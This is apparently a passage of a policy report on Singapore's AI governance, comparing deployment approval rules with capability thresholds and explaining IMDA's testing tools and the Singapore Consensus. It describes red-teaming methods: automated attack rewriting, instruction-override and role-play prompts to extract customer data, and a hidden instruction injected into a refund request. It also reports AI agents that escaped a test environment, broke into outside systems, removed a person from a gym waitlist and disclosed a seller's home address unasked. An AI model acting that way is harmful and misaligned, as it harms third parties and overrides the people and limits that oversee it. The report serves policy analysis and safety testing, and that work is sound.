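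Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four dimensions. Suppose the bank from the earlier example turns its chatbot into an agent that can refund fees and transfer money.

- Assess the risks and limit the agent's powers. Before launch, the bank might let the agent read the account of the customer it is serving but no other, and refund small fees but not approve loans.
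- Keep people accountable at critical points. The bank would decide which actions need a person's approval, such as a large transfer to a new recipient, and who gives it.
- Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life. The bank would test the agent before launch and monitor its actions afterwards. IMDA added a starter kit for such tests in October, as reported by Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*.
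- Help users take responsibility. The bank would tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which data it can see, and would train its own staff.

The second dimension contains the framework's firmest advice. In its reply to Lim, MDDI said organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions to take place without human review". This is an if-then rule, though it applies to an agent's actions and not to a model.

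### Approval rules and capability thresholds

A developer's if-then commitment has six parts, and the approval rule has a version of each.

| Part | Approval rule for an agent | Developer's rule for a model |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | A type of action, such as a payment | A dangerous ability, such as finding unknown software flaws |
| Threshold | High stakes, or impossible to undo | A level of ability that could lead to severe harm |
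| Test | The deployer sorts actions in advance, and the system checks each one | Evaluations of the model, including before release |
| Response | A person reviews the action | Added safeguards or limits |
| If the safeguard is not ready | The action does not go ahead | In some cases, the developer delays release or halts development |
| Who checks | The deployer | Mostly the developer, with some outside review |

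The approval rule is the easier of the two to apply because the bank does not have to measure how capable its agent is. A transfer of S$50,000 needs approval whether a weak or a strong model proposes it. The rule therefore avoids the problem of immature tests that the ministry raised in February. Caution also does little harm, since a customer can usually wait an hour for a transfer, while a developer that delays a model may fall months behind its competitors.

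The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working on a stricter version for finance. Its planned system, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keep records for auditors, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Software would run these checks every time, so they would not depend on a busy employee noticing a problem. But the system would check only whether the agent has permission to make a payment, and an agent with permission could still have misunderstood what the customer wanted.

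One weakness of the approval rule is that the deployer decides what counts as high stakes, and a bank that wants fast service has a reason to set a high threshold. Another is that an agent can do serious harm in small steps. A thousand refunds of S$20 cost as much as one of S$20,000, but the bank might require approval only for the large one. If the bank sends every refund to an employee, the employee may soon start approving them without checking.

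The rule also assumes that the agent stays within the limits its deployer has set, which depends partly on the agent's capabilities. An agent that is bad at hacking will stay out of a database it has no password for, but one that can find unknown flaws in software might get in without reaching the point where a person would be asked to approve. A bank can therefore rely on its access limits only as far as it knows what the underlying model can do, and most of that knowledge comes from the developer's tests.

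Capability thresholds have the opposite weakness, because a model far below OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks could still send a customer's savings to the wrong account. Singapore's approval rule and capability thresholds cover different dangers, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

### Statements in autumn 2026

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Singapore's ministers then began to talk more about the models themselves.

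On 17 September, Teo compared AI with civil aviation. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) quotes the minister as saying that "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" keep passengers safe, and that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026) reports that Teo also said safeguards for advanced AI were still taking shape and would need more research and testing.

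Teo's comparison with aviation fits capability thresholds better than a purely use-based approach. Teo's examples included manufacturing aircraft as well as running airports. Aviation regulators approve a new airliner's design before it carries passengers, and airlines then follow separate rules for crews and maintenance. Singapore's guidance for deployers resembles the rules for airlines. The guidance has no equivalent of design approval, which for AI would mean checking a model before its release. Teo did not propose such a check and gave no date for the new rules, so the post is more a statement of direction than a change of policy.

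Singapore went further at the United Nations the following week, joining the European Union and about 20 other countries in a declaration on frontier AI. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the signatories called for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments, in place of self-regulation by companies. In a speech on 26 September, foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems can do. He also suggested exploring a UN convention on AI safeguards. He thought it was too late to halt development, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake.

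On 2 October, Teo wrote that Singapore needed to observe and test powerful models to understand what they can do. Chee (2026) reports in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* that the minister said the results would help to determine "the limits to set for AI systems, regardless of how they are deployed". In July, the ministry had listed deployment as the first factor in deciding whether to regulate. Teo's sentence could mean that some limits should depend on a model's abilities alone, which would be a move towards capability thresholds. It could also mean only that limits should cover downloaded models as well as those that companies offer online.

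The statements in Parliament a few days later were more cautious. They followed news that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health system in June. Teo's written reply on 6 October again focused on uses of AI. It said that Singapore was continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

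The next day, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament that the risks of agents were "extensions of existing challenges" and that the government was reviewing how to adapt and strengthen its rules. The reply to Low a year earlier was worded almost identically. In the meantime, the government had published and updated its framework for agents, but it had not announced any binding rules as a result of the review. *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) quotes Teo as saying in July that the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood". That remark is in some tension with Tan's description, because it is hard to be confident that existing rules cover risks that are not fully understood.

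Alex Yam asked Tan whether AI developers had to notify the Singapore authorities promptly of incidents. OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August but told the authorities there only weeks later. AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) reports Tan's reply that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility and that existing reporting rules would stay under review. Tan did not identify any duty on developers to report. However, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026), by the journalist Elysia Tan, notes that regulators already work with the operators of critical systems on safeguards, some of them compulsory.

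Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a pilot for reporting AI incidents at an online meeting on 28 October of the countries behind the declaration. Countries would agree on categories of incident and share information about them, including near misses, as happens in aviation. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong pointed out that what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, and that near misses may not trigger existing reporting duties. The pilot would give governments some evidence of their own, but participation would be voluntary.

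### Dangers that arise before deployment

The main objection to the government's position is that regulating uses comes too late for the most dangerous models, because officials can examine how people use a model only once people have it. If a model turns out to be able to help a novice make a pathogen, the government cannot undo any help the model has already given, and nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

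The break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, happened during OpenAI's own testing, and one of the models involved was an internal prototype, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency. No bank or hospital had deployed the prototype, so guidance for deployers could not have prevented the incident. OpenAI had limited its models' access by running them in a closed test environment, but the models got out.

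The government replies that developers' safeguards would not be enough either. Teo conceded on 2 October that these safeguards were important, but said that malicious users could turn to openly available models and run them without oversight. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) lists testing before release among the safeguards that such users can get around. On this view, promises by a few companies abroad give Singapore only limited protection, because an attacker needs only one capable model from a developer that made no such promise. Singapore should therefore focus on defences that work whichever model the attacker uses. Teo said it had "no better alternative" to stronger cyber defences, which include fixing software flaws quickly, watching networks for unusual behaviour and using AI to find weaknesses first.

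This is a good argument for strengthening defences, but a weaker one against capability thresholds. Safeguards that some attackers can avoid may still stop others, and they give defenders time to prepare before an openly available model catches up. Open models also make testing before release more important, because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already control. The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, which Balakrishnan named among the main risks at the UN. A hospital can fix a software flaw within days, but it cannot protect its patients from a new pathogen that quickly.

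The government can also argue that regulating uses does not always mean waiting for harm. Parliament passed the law against manipulated election content in October 2024, about half a year before the general election of May 2025. It could act early because it knew an election was coming and fake videos of politicians had already appeared elsewhere. But nobody knows in advance which model will first be able to help a novice make a pathogen. Finding out in time would take tests before release, which Balakrishnan called for at the UN but Singapore does not require.

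## How Singapore's testing tools and accredited testers work

Singapore's free software and guidance for testing AI before release are mostly for AI applications. IMDA started with AI Verify, a toolkit for conventional AI, such as a credit-scoring model for loans. It has since worked with the AI Verify Foundation to add software for testing language models, two testing guides, a scheme that introduces companies to outside testers, and a programme that accredits the testers.

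### AI Verify

AI Verify combines technical tests, in which software measures how a model behaves, with process checks, in which a company documents how it manages its AI. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2023), the company can carry out both itself or bring in an independent assessor.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. For the technical tests, the bank loads the model and a set of past applications into the toolkit. The software treats the model as a black box: it feeds in the applications and checks only the resulting decisions. The tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness. They can show, for example, whether the model wrongly rejects women more often than men, which details affected its decisions most, and whether a small error in the data would change the outcome. The toolkit supports models that learn from examples with known answers, such as past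 loans and whether customers repaid them. Version 2.0 can handle tables and images, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

The process checks cover all 11 of AI Verify's governance principles, including some that software cannot easily measure, such as human oversight. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* divides the principles into outcomes, processes for achieving them, and evidence that the company followed those processes. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) lists one such outcome, that organisations "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms". The bank might submit its testing schedule and latest results as evidence. A company with good records could do well on these checks even if its model were mediocre, so the technical tests are also important.

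The toolkit then puts the results into a report. The report might show the fairness results as a bar chart and the share of safety criteria the system meets as a pie chart, as in an example from the AI Verify Foundation. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that companies can share these reports with stakeholders to demonstrate transparency. The bank does not have to publish its report or act on a poor result.

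In 2025, the foundation updated the testing framework, which now has process checks for generative AI and software for completing them. The toolkit's technical tests are still mainly for conventional models, and companies test language models with Project Moonshot instead.

### Project Moonshot

IMDA launched Moonshot in 2024 as an open-source tool for testing language models and the applications that companies build on them. A user first connects Moonshot to the system they want to test. For a model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, this requires only an API key, a code that gives software access to the model. To test its own chatbot, a company writes a short program called a connector.

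The user then chooses the tests. The AI Verify Foundation compares benchmarks to exam questions. Moonshot packages benchmarks as "recipes", which combine a set of prompts with a way of scoring the answers, and groups the recipes into "cookbooks". Because benchmarks are fixed lists, Moonshot also offers automated red teaming, in which software generates attacks. In advanced versions, one language model attacks the system, scores the reply and rewrites its prompt until the attack succeeds.

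The AI Verify Foundation illustrates the scoring with a test for data disclosure. Moonshot sends the application prompts designed to extract protected information. Another model, GPT-4o, classifies each answer as acceptable or not. Moonshot then converts the application's refusal rate into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means better protection.

A chatbot that refused every request would get full marks on this score. IMDA recommends also testing whether the application still answers legitimate questions. The judge can also make mistakes. For one benchmark of harmful content, Moonshot uses a specialised judge, LlamaGuard-2-8B, because it missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives IMDA considered.

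### The starter kit for language-model applications

Moonshot leaves open which tests a company needs and what score is good enough. IMDA addresses both questions in its starter kit, which it wrote for companies that are about to launch an application. It published version 1.0 in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the draft. The kit covers five common risks:

- hallucination and inaccuracy, meaning made-up or wrong answers
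- bias in decisions
- undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with crimes
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which try to make the application ignore its safety rules

A company using the kit first identifies the relevant risks and sets thresholds, or pass marks, then runs the tests, and finally analyses the results. IMDA rejects a universal threshold because a medical application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. Each organisation has to set its own thresholds, preferably before testing, so that the results don't influence its choice. It may still adjust a threshold up or down afterwards if it documents the evidence for doing so.

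For the worst harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", a non-negotiable standard. An application should give no harmful answers to benchmark prompts about terrorism, child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and if it gives any, the company should fix and retest it until it gives none. This is close to an if-then commitment, because the company knows the threshold and the response before it runs the test. But the hard gate is only advice, and unlike a capability threshold, which concerns what a model is able to do, it applies to what an application produces with its safeguards on.

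For other risks, a company can compare its application with the staff who used to do the job, a rival product, the underlying model or the application's previous version. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) sets a default threshold of 95% safe responses in Litmus, its 1,600-prompt testing service for government agencies. The reasoning is that most users are harmless and no application can withstand every clever attack. But a single failure on a high-stakes matter calls for investigation, whatever the overall score.

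The company first tests the application's answers as a user would see them. If the answers fall short, it separately tests parts such as the filters, the written instructions to the model and the retrieval system. Testing the parts can also reveal faults even when the answer is good, such as when a chatbot answers correctly after retrieving the wrong document.

### Six leaks in 300 prompts

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has a customer chatbot that can look up account records, and it hires an outside tester before launch. The chatbot is open to the public and has access to personal data, so the bank and the tester prioritize testing for data leakage and adversarial prompts.

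IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for data leakage because sensitive data differ between applications. The tester therefore writes 30 requests for another customer's details and combines each with ten attack techniques, making 300 prompts. The techniques include ordering the chatbot to forget its instructions and role play, in which the user might claim to be a branch manager. The tester also adds invented customers to a test copy of the database, so that leaks are easy to spot and harm nobody.

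The tester connects the chatbot to Moonshot and runs the prompts. Software searches the answers for the invented account numbers, a language model judges the less clear cases, and a person checks a sample. They find leaks in six of the 300 answers, a leakage rate of 2%.

Whether the chatbot has passed depends on the mark the bank chose beforehand.

| Possible pass mark | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 95% safe answers, the default in Litmus | Pass |
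| No worse than the previous version, which leaked in 1% of answers | Fail |
| No leaks at all | Fail |

IMDA describes a public chatbot's disclosure of clients' sensitive financial information as an immediate violation, and it recommends hard gates where harm would be severe or irreversible. A bank that took this guidance seriously would probably choose a threshold of zero. But IMDA's examples of a zero threshold don't include customer data, and the decision is the bank's.

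An estimate from 300 prompts is uncertain, and the average can also hide differences between attack techniques. Suppose all six leaks came from the 30 prompts that used role play. The leakage rate is then 20% for role play and zero for everything else. If each attempt succeeds independently, an attacker would need about 35 attempts at the average rate of 2% to have an even chance of getting some data, but only about three using role play. IMDA recommends breaking down results by attack technique for reasons like this, and warns that an application with 99% accuracy may fail dangerously in the other 1%.

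The tester then looks for the cause. It might find that the chatbot retrieves the records of anyone the user mentions and relies on written instructions to keep them secret. The bank could fix this by giving the chatbot access only to the records of the customer who has logged in. The tester then runs all 300 prompts again and adds ordinary requests, such as customers asking for their own balances, to check that the chatbot is still useful.

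The final report would describe the prompts and the scoring, give the leakage rates before and after the fix, and list any remaining failures. The bank's managers would then decide whether to launch. The tester can advise against it, but neither the tester nor IMDA can use the guidance to block the launch. If the chatbot still leaked in 2% of answers, the bank could relax its pass mark and stay within the guidance, as long as it had documented evidence that the failures were minor or that other safeguards would catch them.

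The bank's binding duties come from elsewhere, chiefly the Personal Data Protection Act. As the law firm HSF Kramer explains, the Act requires the bank to keep personal data secure. The leaks in the test were not a data breach, because the customers were invented. But if the bank knew about the leaks and launched anyway, it would struggle to argue later that it had protected its real customers properly.

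### The starter kit for AI agents

In October 2026, IMDA published a second kit, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, with guidance on examining an agent's actions throughout a task. This matters because an agent can give a good answer after doing something it should not have done, whereas most of what can go wrong with a chatbot shows up in its answers. Chee reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, as well as the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

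AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps. They might work as follows for an agent that refunds bank fees:

- Identify risks. The agent might pay the wrong customer or open accounts it has no reason to read.
- Design tests. The tester could ask for an ordinary refund but hide an instruction in the customer's message to pay it ten times.
- Analyse results and logs. The logs show which tools the agent used, which records it opened and whether it kept to its permissions.
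- Monitor and retest. The bank watches the agent after launch and repeats the tests, for instance when it changes the underlying model.

Logs matter because an agent can get the right result by a bad method. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success. In another of Ng's examples, an agent handling an online sale gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller.

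A log shows only what an agent did during the test, though. If the refund agent never came across a flaw it could exploit, its log would show no problems, and the bank would have learned little about the agent's ability to break into other systems.

### The Assurance Pilot and the Sandbox

IMDA and the foundation based much of this guidance on tests of real products. In February 2025, they launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025). About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, France, Taiwan and the United States. The pilot covered only products that were live or due to go live, and each tester had to be independent of the organisation whose application it tested.

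The pairs included the following:

| Deployer | Tester | Application | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Softserve | Summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or follow-up advice |
| Changi Airport | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Chatbot for travellers | Harmful answers and needless refusals |
| Standard Chartered | PwC | Draft emails to wealthy clients | Breaking rules on investment advice |
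| MIND Interview | Fairly | Screening of job candidates | Unfair bias |
| NCS | Parasoft | Coding assistant | Poor or insecure code |
| CheckMate | Advai | Scam and fact checker | Attackers who make it label scams as genuine |

Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the deployers' most common concern, followed by breaches of existing rules and harmful content. Public benchmarks were of little use for checking accuracy because none covers a particular company's internal documents. Testers used benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications. More often, they simulated unusual situations or created questions for the specific product. Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the applications.

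The hospital's case shows why testers often had to look inside an application. Softserve first compared the final summaries and recommendations with a medical expert's version. It then checked separately whether the application had extracted the right facts from the original reports, and whether those facts led to the recommended follow-up under the standard medical guideline. A general score for summary quality can miss a serious error. For example, a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps may be useless even if it covers everything else well.

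Language models judged the answers in 14 of the 17 cases because people could not read enough of them. The foundation considers such judges necessary but recommends that experts check their work. It found that organisations underestimated how much of the experts' time these checks would take.

Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many pairs needed a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. That is manageable for a bank, but it will not uncover rare failures. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimated in the pilot report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, and IMDA repeated the figure in its starter kit. The estimate is much too low. If prompts fail independently, 10,000 prompts would miss such a failure more than a third of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

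The pilot is good evidence that outside testing is practical, but it shows little about how safe the 17 applications were, because IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results. A few findings became public. For example, Vulcan tested a manufacturer's internal chatbot in English and Chinese and found that safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese. This matters in Singapore, where a bank's customers may write in any of several languages.

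The pilot led to a longer-running scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also introduces companies to testers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) specifies that the scheme is for applications, not the foundation models underneath them. Companies may get part of the tester's fee paid. They do not have to use the starter kit or Moonshot. Regulators can take part as observers unless the company objects.

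Participants in the Sandbox are expected to publish some details of their tests, including how they decided what counted as a good result. The results stay confidential between the company and the tester unless they agree to share them, so the public could learn that the bank's pass mark was 95% without learning whether its chatbot had reached it. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to join and let outsiders attack their products. It also means the government does not automatically learn about a serious failure.

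Most uptake figures are counts of organisations. The AI Verify Foundation has more than 200 members, but a company can join without testing anything. The pilot's 17 applications are better evidence of uptake, but there are few of them, and the participants were volunteers who were probably more interested in testing than most organisations.

### Accredited testers

A company that wants an outside test still has to judge whether a tester is any good. The 2024 framework called for a way to accredit testers, and Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in Asia.

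According to the *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the AI Verify Foundation's technical assessment checks the services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the starter kit. The foundation also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. Firms must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which a firm must reapply.

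On 14 October, Ng announced the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five are also listed as testers in the pilot, so the programme has so far recognised firms that the foundation already knew. IMDA also lists Resaro as a premier member of the foundation. That does not show that Resaro was favoured, but the foundation would be in a stronger position if another body accredited its members.

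Accreditation covers only the competencies a firm has demonstrated, and Ng said it does not mean the firm can test every type of AI system. A firm that is good at tricking chatbots into revealing data may know nothing about medical summaries, so a general approval could lead a hospital to hire the wrong tester. The foundation also warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system. The organisation that hires the tester remains responsible for accepting the risk. Hiring one of the five firms would have given the bank better reason to trust the 2% figure, but the bank would still have had to decide whether 2% was acceptable.

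The foundation's published criteria do not mention a tester's independence from its clients. The bank chooses and pays the tester, and a tester that wants more work has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its risk reports are stricter about independence.

Common methods would make it harder for a tester to choose an easy test. In April 2026, the government agency Enterprise Singapore described the country's proposal for an international standard on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. The proposal builds on AI Verify, the starter kit and the Sandbox, and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. If two banks tested their chatbots in the same way and published the results, a customer could at least see which chatbot leaked less information.

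### What the tools leave to model developers

Some of these tools touch on dangerous capabilities, but none of them measures how dangerous a model could be.

| Tool or programme | Models or applications? | Dangerous capabilities? | Does a bad result trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Conventional models, with process checks for generative AI as well | No | No |
| Project Moonshot | Both | Only through prompts that ask for harmful content | No |
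| Starter kit for language-model applications | Applications | Only whether the application gives harmful help with its safeguards on | No, though IMDA recommends fixing and retesting |
| Starter kit for agents | Agents as companies deploy them | Unauthorised actions, but not the full extent of what the model can do | No |
| Pilot and Sandbox | Applications | Not among the main risks that deployers chose | No |
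| Tester accreditation | Firms that test applications | Not among the published criteria | No |

The starter kit for language-model applications comes closest, because IMDA's definition of undesirable content includes help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A chatbot would fail if it gave such help and pass if it refused all 300 requests for it. But a pass would not show whether the underlying model lacked knowledge of weapons or had extensive knowledge and was well trained to refuse. Only a test like OpenAI's, run on a version of the model that rarely refuses, could distinguish these cases.

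IMDA expects companies to use the developers' own tests. It notes in the starter kit that most major developers test their models for performance and safety, and that a company can use the results to judge how likely a risk is. It also points readers to the 2023 catalogue, which includes a category of extreme risks. But it does not say what a company should do if the developer has published no results for a given risk.

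Singapore's testing tools add to a developer's own tests and could not replace them. In the pilot report, the AI Verify Foundation described the existing work on model safety and capability as "necessary, but not sufficient" for the wide use of AI in places such as hospitals and banks. It also called for a shift from the safety of foundation models to the reliability of whole systems. That call gives some support to the view that Singapore was replacing work on models with work on applications, but the Foundation's description of model work as necessary fits the tools better.

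## The researchers' case for shared thresholds: the Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

Singapore's own testing tools mostly test applications, but the government has twice invited researchers from around the world to discuss the underlying models. These discussions produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which lists the scientific problems the participants most want solved. Its two editions, published in 2025 and 2026, go further on thresholds than any of the government's own guidance.

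### The two meetings

The first edition came out of a conference on 26 April 2025, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. A committee of eight academics planned the conference: Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Quebec institute Mila, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

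The committee drew its draft of *The Singapore Consensus* from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, and from other lists of research priorities, including ones by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The participants then commented over several rounds. In a notice of 8 May, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), Singapore AISI called the result a living document and invited further views.

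The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and the new edition followed in July. IMDA argued in its *International Scientific Exchange* that countries had to cooperate to make the most of limited resources. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), all eight members of the original committee stayed on and six people joined them. The newcomers included Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. IMDA staff also helped coordinate the writing of both editions.

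| Contributors from | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| American universities and research groups | Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, RAND and others | Berkeley, Harvard, the Center for AI Safety and others |
| Large Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
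| Chinese research institutions | Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Lab and others | Tsinghua, Fudan, the Shanghai AI Lab, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and others |
| Foreign public bodies | AI institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and France, and the EU AI Office | AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, the EU AI Office and India's IT ministry |

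The addition of the Chinese companies matters most, because an agreement on thresholds would be much less useful without them. Neither list includes an American federal agency, though most of the leading developers are American.

Contributors to the first edition spoke for themselves and not for their employers, so the participation of two OpenAI researchers does not mean that the company accepted any of it. The writers revised the text until they thought it reflected broad agreement, without a vote on each sentence. In 2026 they acknowledged that contributors still disagreed about which research should come first.

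Both editions cover general-purpose AI and exclude research on AI policy. The participants could therefore discuss how to measure a model's danger without settling who may stop its release, which is the hardest part of an if-then commitment. Leaving that question out probably made it easier for American and Chinese participants to agree, but their agreement does not cover it.

### Thresholds in the 2025 edition

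The first edition has three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. It discusses thresholds mainly in the first part. Song and colleagues write that risk assessments help determine whether risks cross "thresholds that demand specific action", such as measures to reduce the danger. Their example is a system that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, which people might consider an unacceptable risk.

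This is close to how developers' frameworks work. The contributors note that thresholds often rest on measurable things, such as a model's evaluation results, and they cite the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as cases where major decisions already depend on risk assessment. In the Consensus, a threshold comes with an obligation to act, whereas Singapore's 2024 framework only left "space for" policymakers to set thresholds.

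But the researchers did not think the thresholds were ready. They listed technical "red lines" as a subject for future work, along with better evaluations, common testing procedures, and ways to keep test questions secret so that developers cannot game the tests.

The researchers also want better metrology, the science of measurement. For example, a model's score on a test of whether it could help a novice make a pathogen might reflect its skill at multiple-choice questions, or its general knowledge of biology more than its ability to help with a weapon. Even a good test might not predict what a novice would achieve in a real laboratory. Song and colleagues find all these weaknesses in existing benchmarks and audits.

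The researchers argue that better measurement would make capability thresholds more precise and reduce the need for large safety margins. Suppose a developer believes that models become dangerous at a true ability of 60, but its test can be wrong by up to 15 points. To be safe, the developer has to act when a model scores 45. If the error shrinks to 5 points, the developer can wait until a model scores 55 and will hold back fewer harmless models.

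The same example shows that a developer can use a threshold before the measurement is good, as long as it accepts a wide margin. The researchers present metrology as a way to improve thresholds and never call it a requirement. The 2025 edition therefore only partly supports a government that wants to wait for the science to improve. Waiting avoids false alarms, but someone still has to judge whether they would be worse than missing a dangerous model.

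IMDA officials presented the first edition to an international audience in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. They repeat the researchers' description of risk assessment almost word for word, but omit the phrase about crossing thresholds and write only that assessments determine whether risks "demand specific action". They may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but the omission is odd if IMDA saw thresholds as a central result of the conference.

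### Why rivals might share thresholds

Song and colleagues call some research an "area of mutual interest", meaning that companies or countries could gain by sharing it even with competitors. Their first example is carefully defined risk thresholds. According to *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*, The Decoder's news report on the first edition, competing companies could jointly set such thresholds as triggers for countermeasures.

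The Singapore Consensus argues that competing AI companies can benefit from sharing some safety knowledge. If one company's model helps someone release a pathogen, the victims could be anywhere, and the public may turn against every company's models. Some safety knowledge offers hardly any commercial advantage, so a company that shares it gives up little and may prevent a disaster that would hurt it too. The paper compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards.

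The argument works well for the definition of a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish their definitions, and competitors seem to gain little by reading them. If all three used the same definition, outsiders could compare their models more easily.

It works less well for obeying a threshold, which can be expensive. Suppose two developers each have a model that has crossed an agreed threshold, and neither has adequate safeguards. Waiting for safeguards would cost a developer $1.5 billion in sales. Each release without them has a 10% chance of causing an incident that would cost each developer $10 billion, so the expected cost is $1 billion to the developer that releases and $1 billion to its rival.

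| | The other waits | The other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of waiting | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Expected cost of releasing | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Each company saves $500 million by releasing, whatever the other does. But if both release, each expects to lose $2 billion, compared with $1.5 billion if both wait. Both would therefore benefit from a rule that binds them both, but a shared definition of the threshold does not provide one. Anthropic's commitment to delay depends on its competitors' position, which reflects the same difficulty.

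Aircraft manufacturers don't face this problem to the same degree, because Boeing cannot win customers from Airbus by skipping the safety tests that regulators require. The two companies share information in addition to meeting compulsory standards, and Singapore has set no such standards for AI models. Crashes are also public, whereas an AI developer may be the only one to know that its unreleased model can break into a bank's computer systems. The comparison therefore supports combining shared information with regulation more than it supports relying on sharing alone.

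The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that a company that discovers a global danger may well want to warn others, but that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share. The same problem affects thresholds. A phrase such as "significant help with a biological weapon" is safe to publish, but a more precise threshold might have to specify which laboratory steps the model can explain, and that list could help an attacker.

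Governments have further reasons to hold back from shared thresholds. No government wants terrorists to have a pathogen, but many would like a model that finds flaws in other countries' software. A shared threshold for biological weapons therefore looks more achievable than one for cyberattacks. Relations between the United States and China are not helping. Brookings titled its background briefing for a July policy dialogue *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

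Singapore's ministers have nevertheless taken up the idea of common interests. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told a forum on China in September that countries could find common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication despite their different rules (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). When Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed the incident-reporting pilot in October, he argued that the lessons of a serious incident should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne.

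CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan went further at the United Nations, calling for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution. An institution with real authority could set a rule that applies to both developers in the example, which they now lack. It would need the agreement of the countries where the developers are based, and Singapore is not one of the main ones.

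### What changed in the 2026 edition

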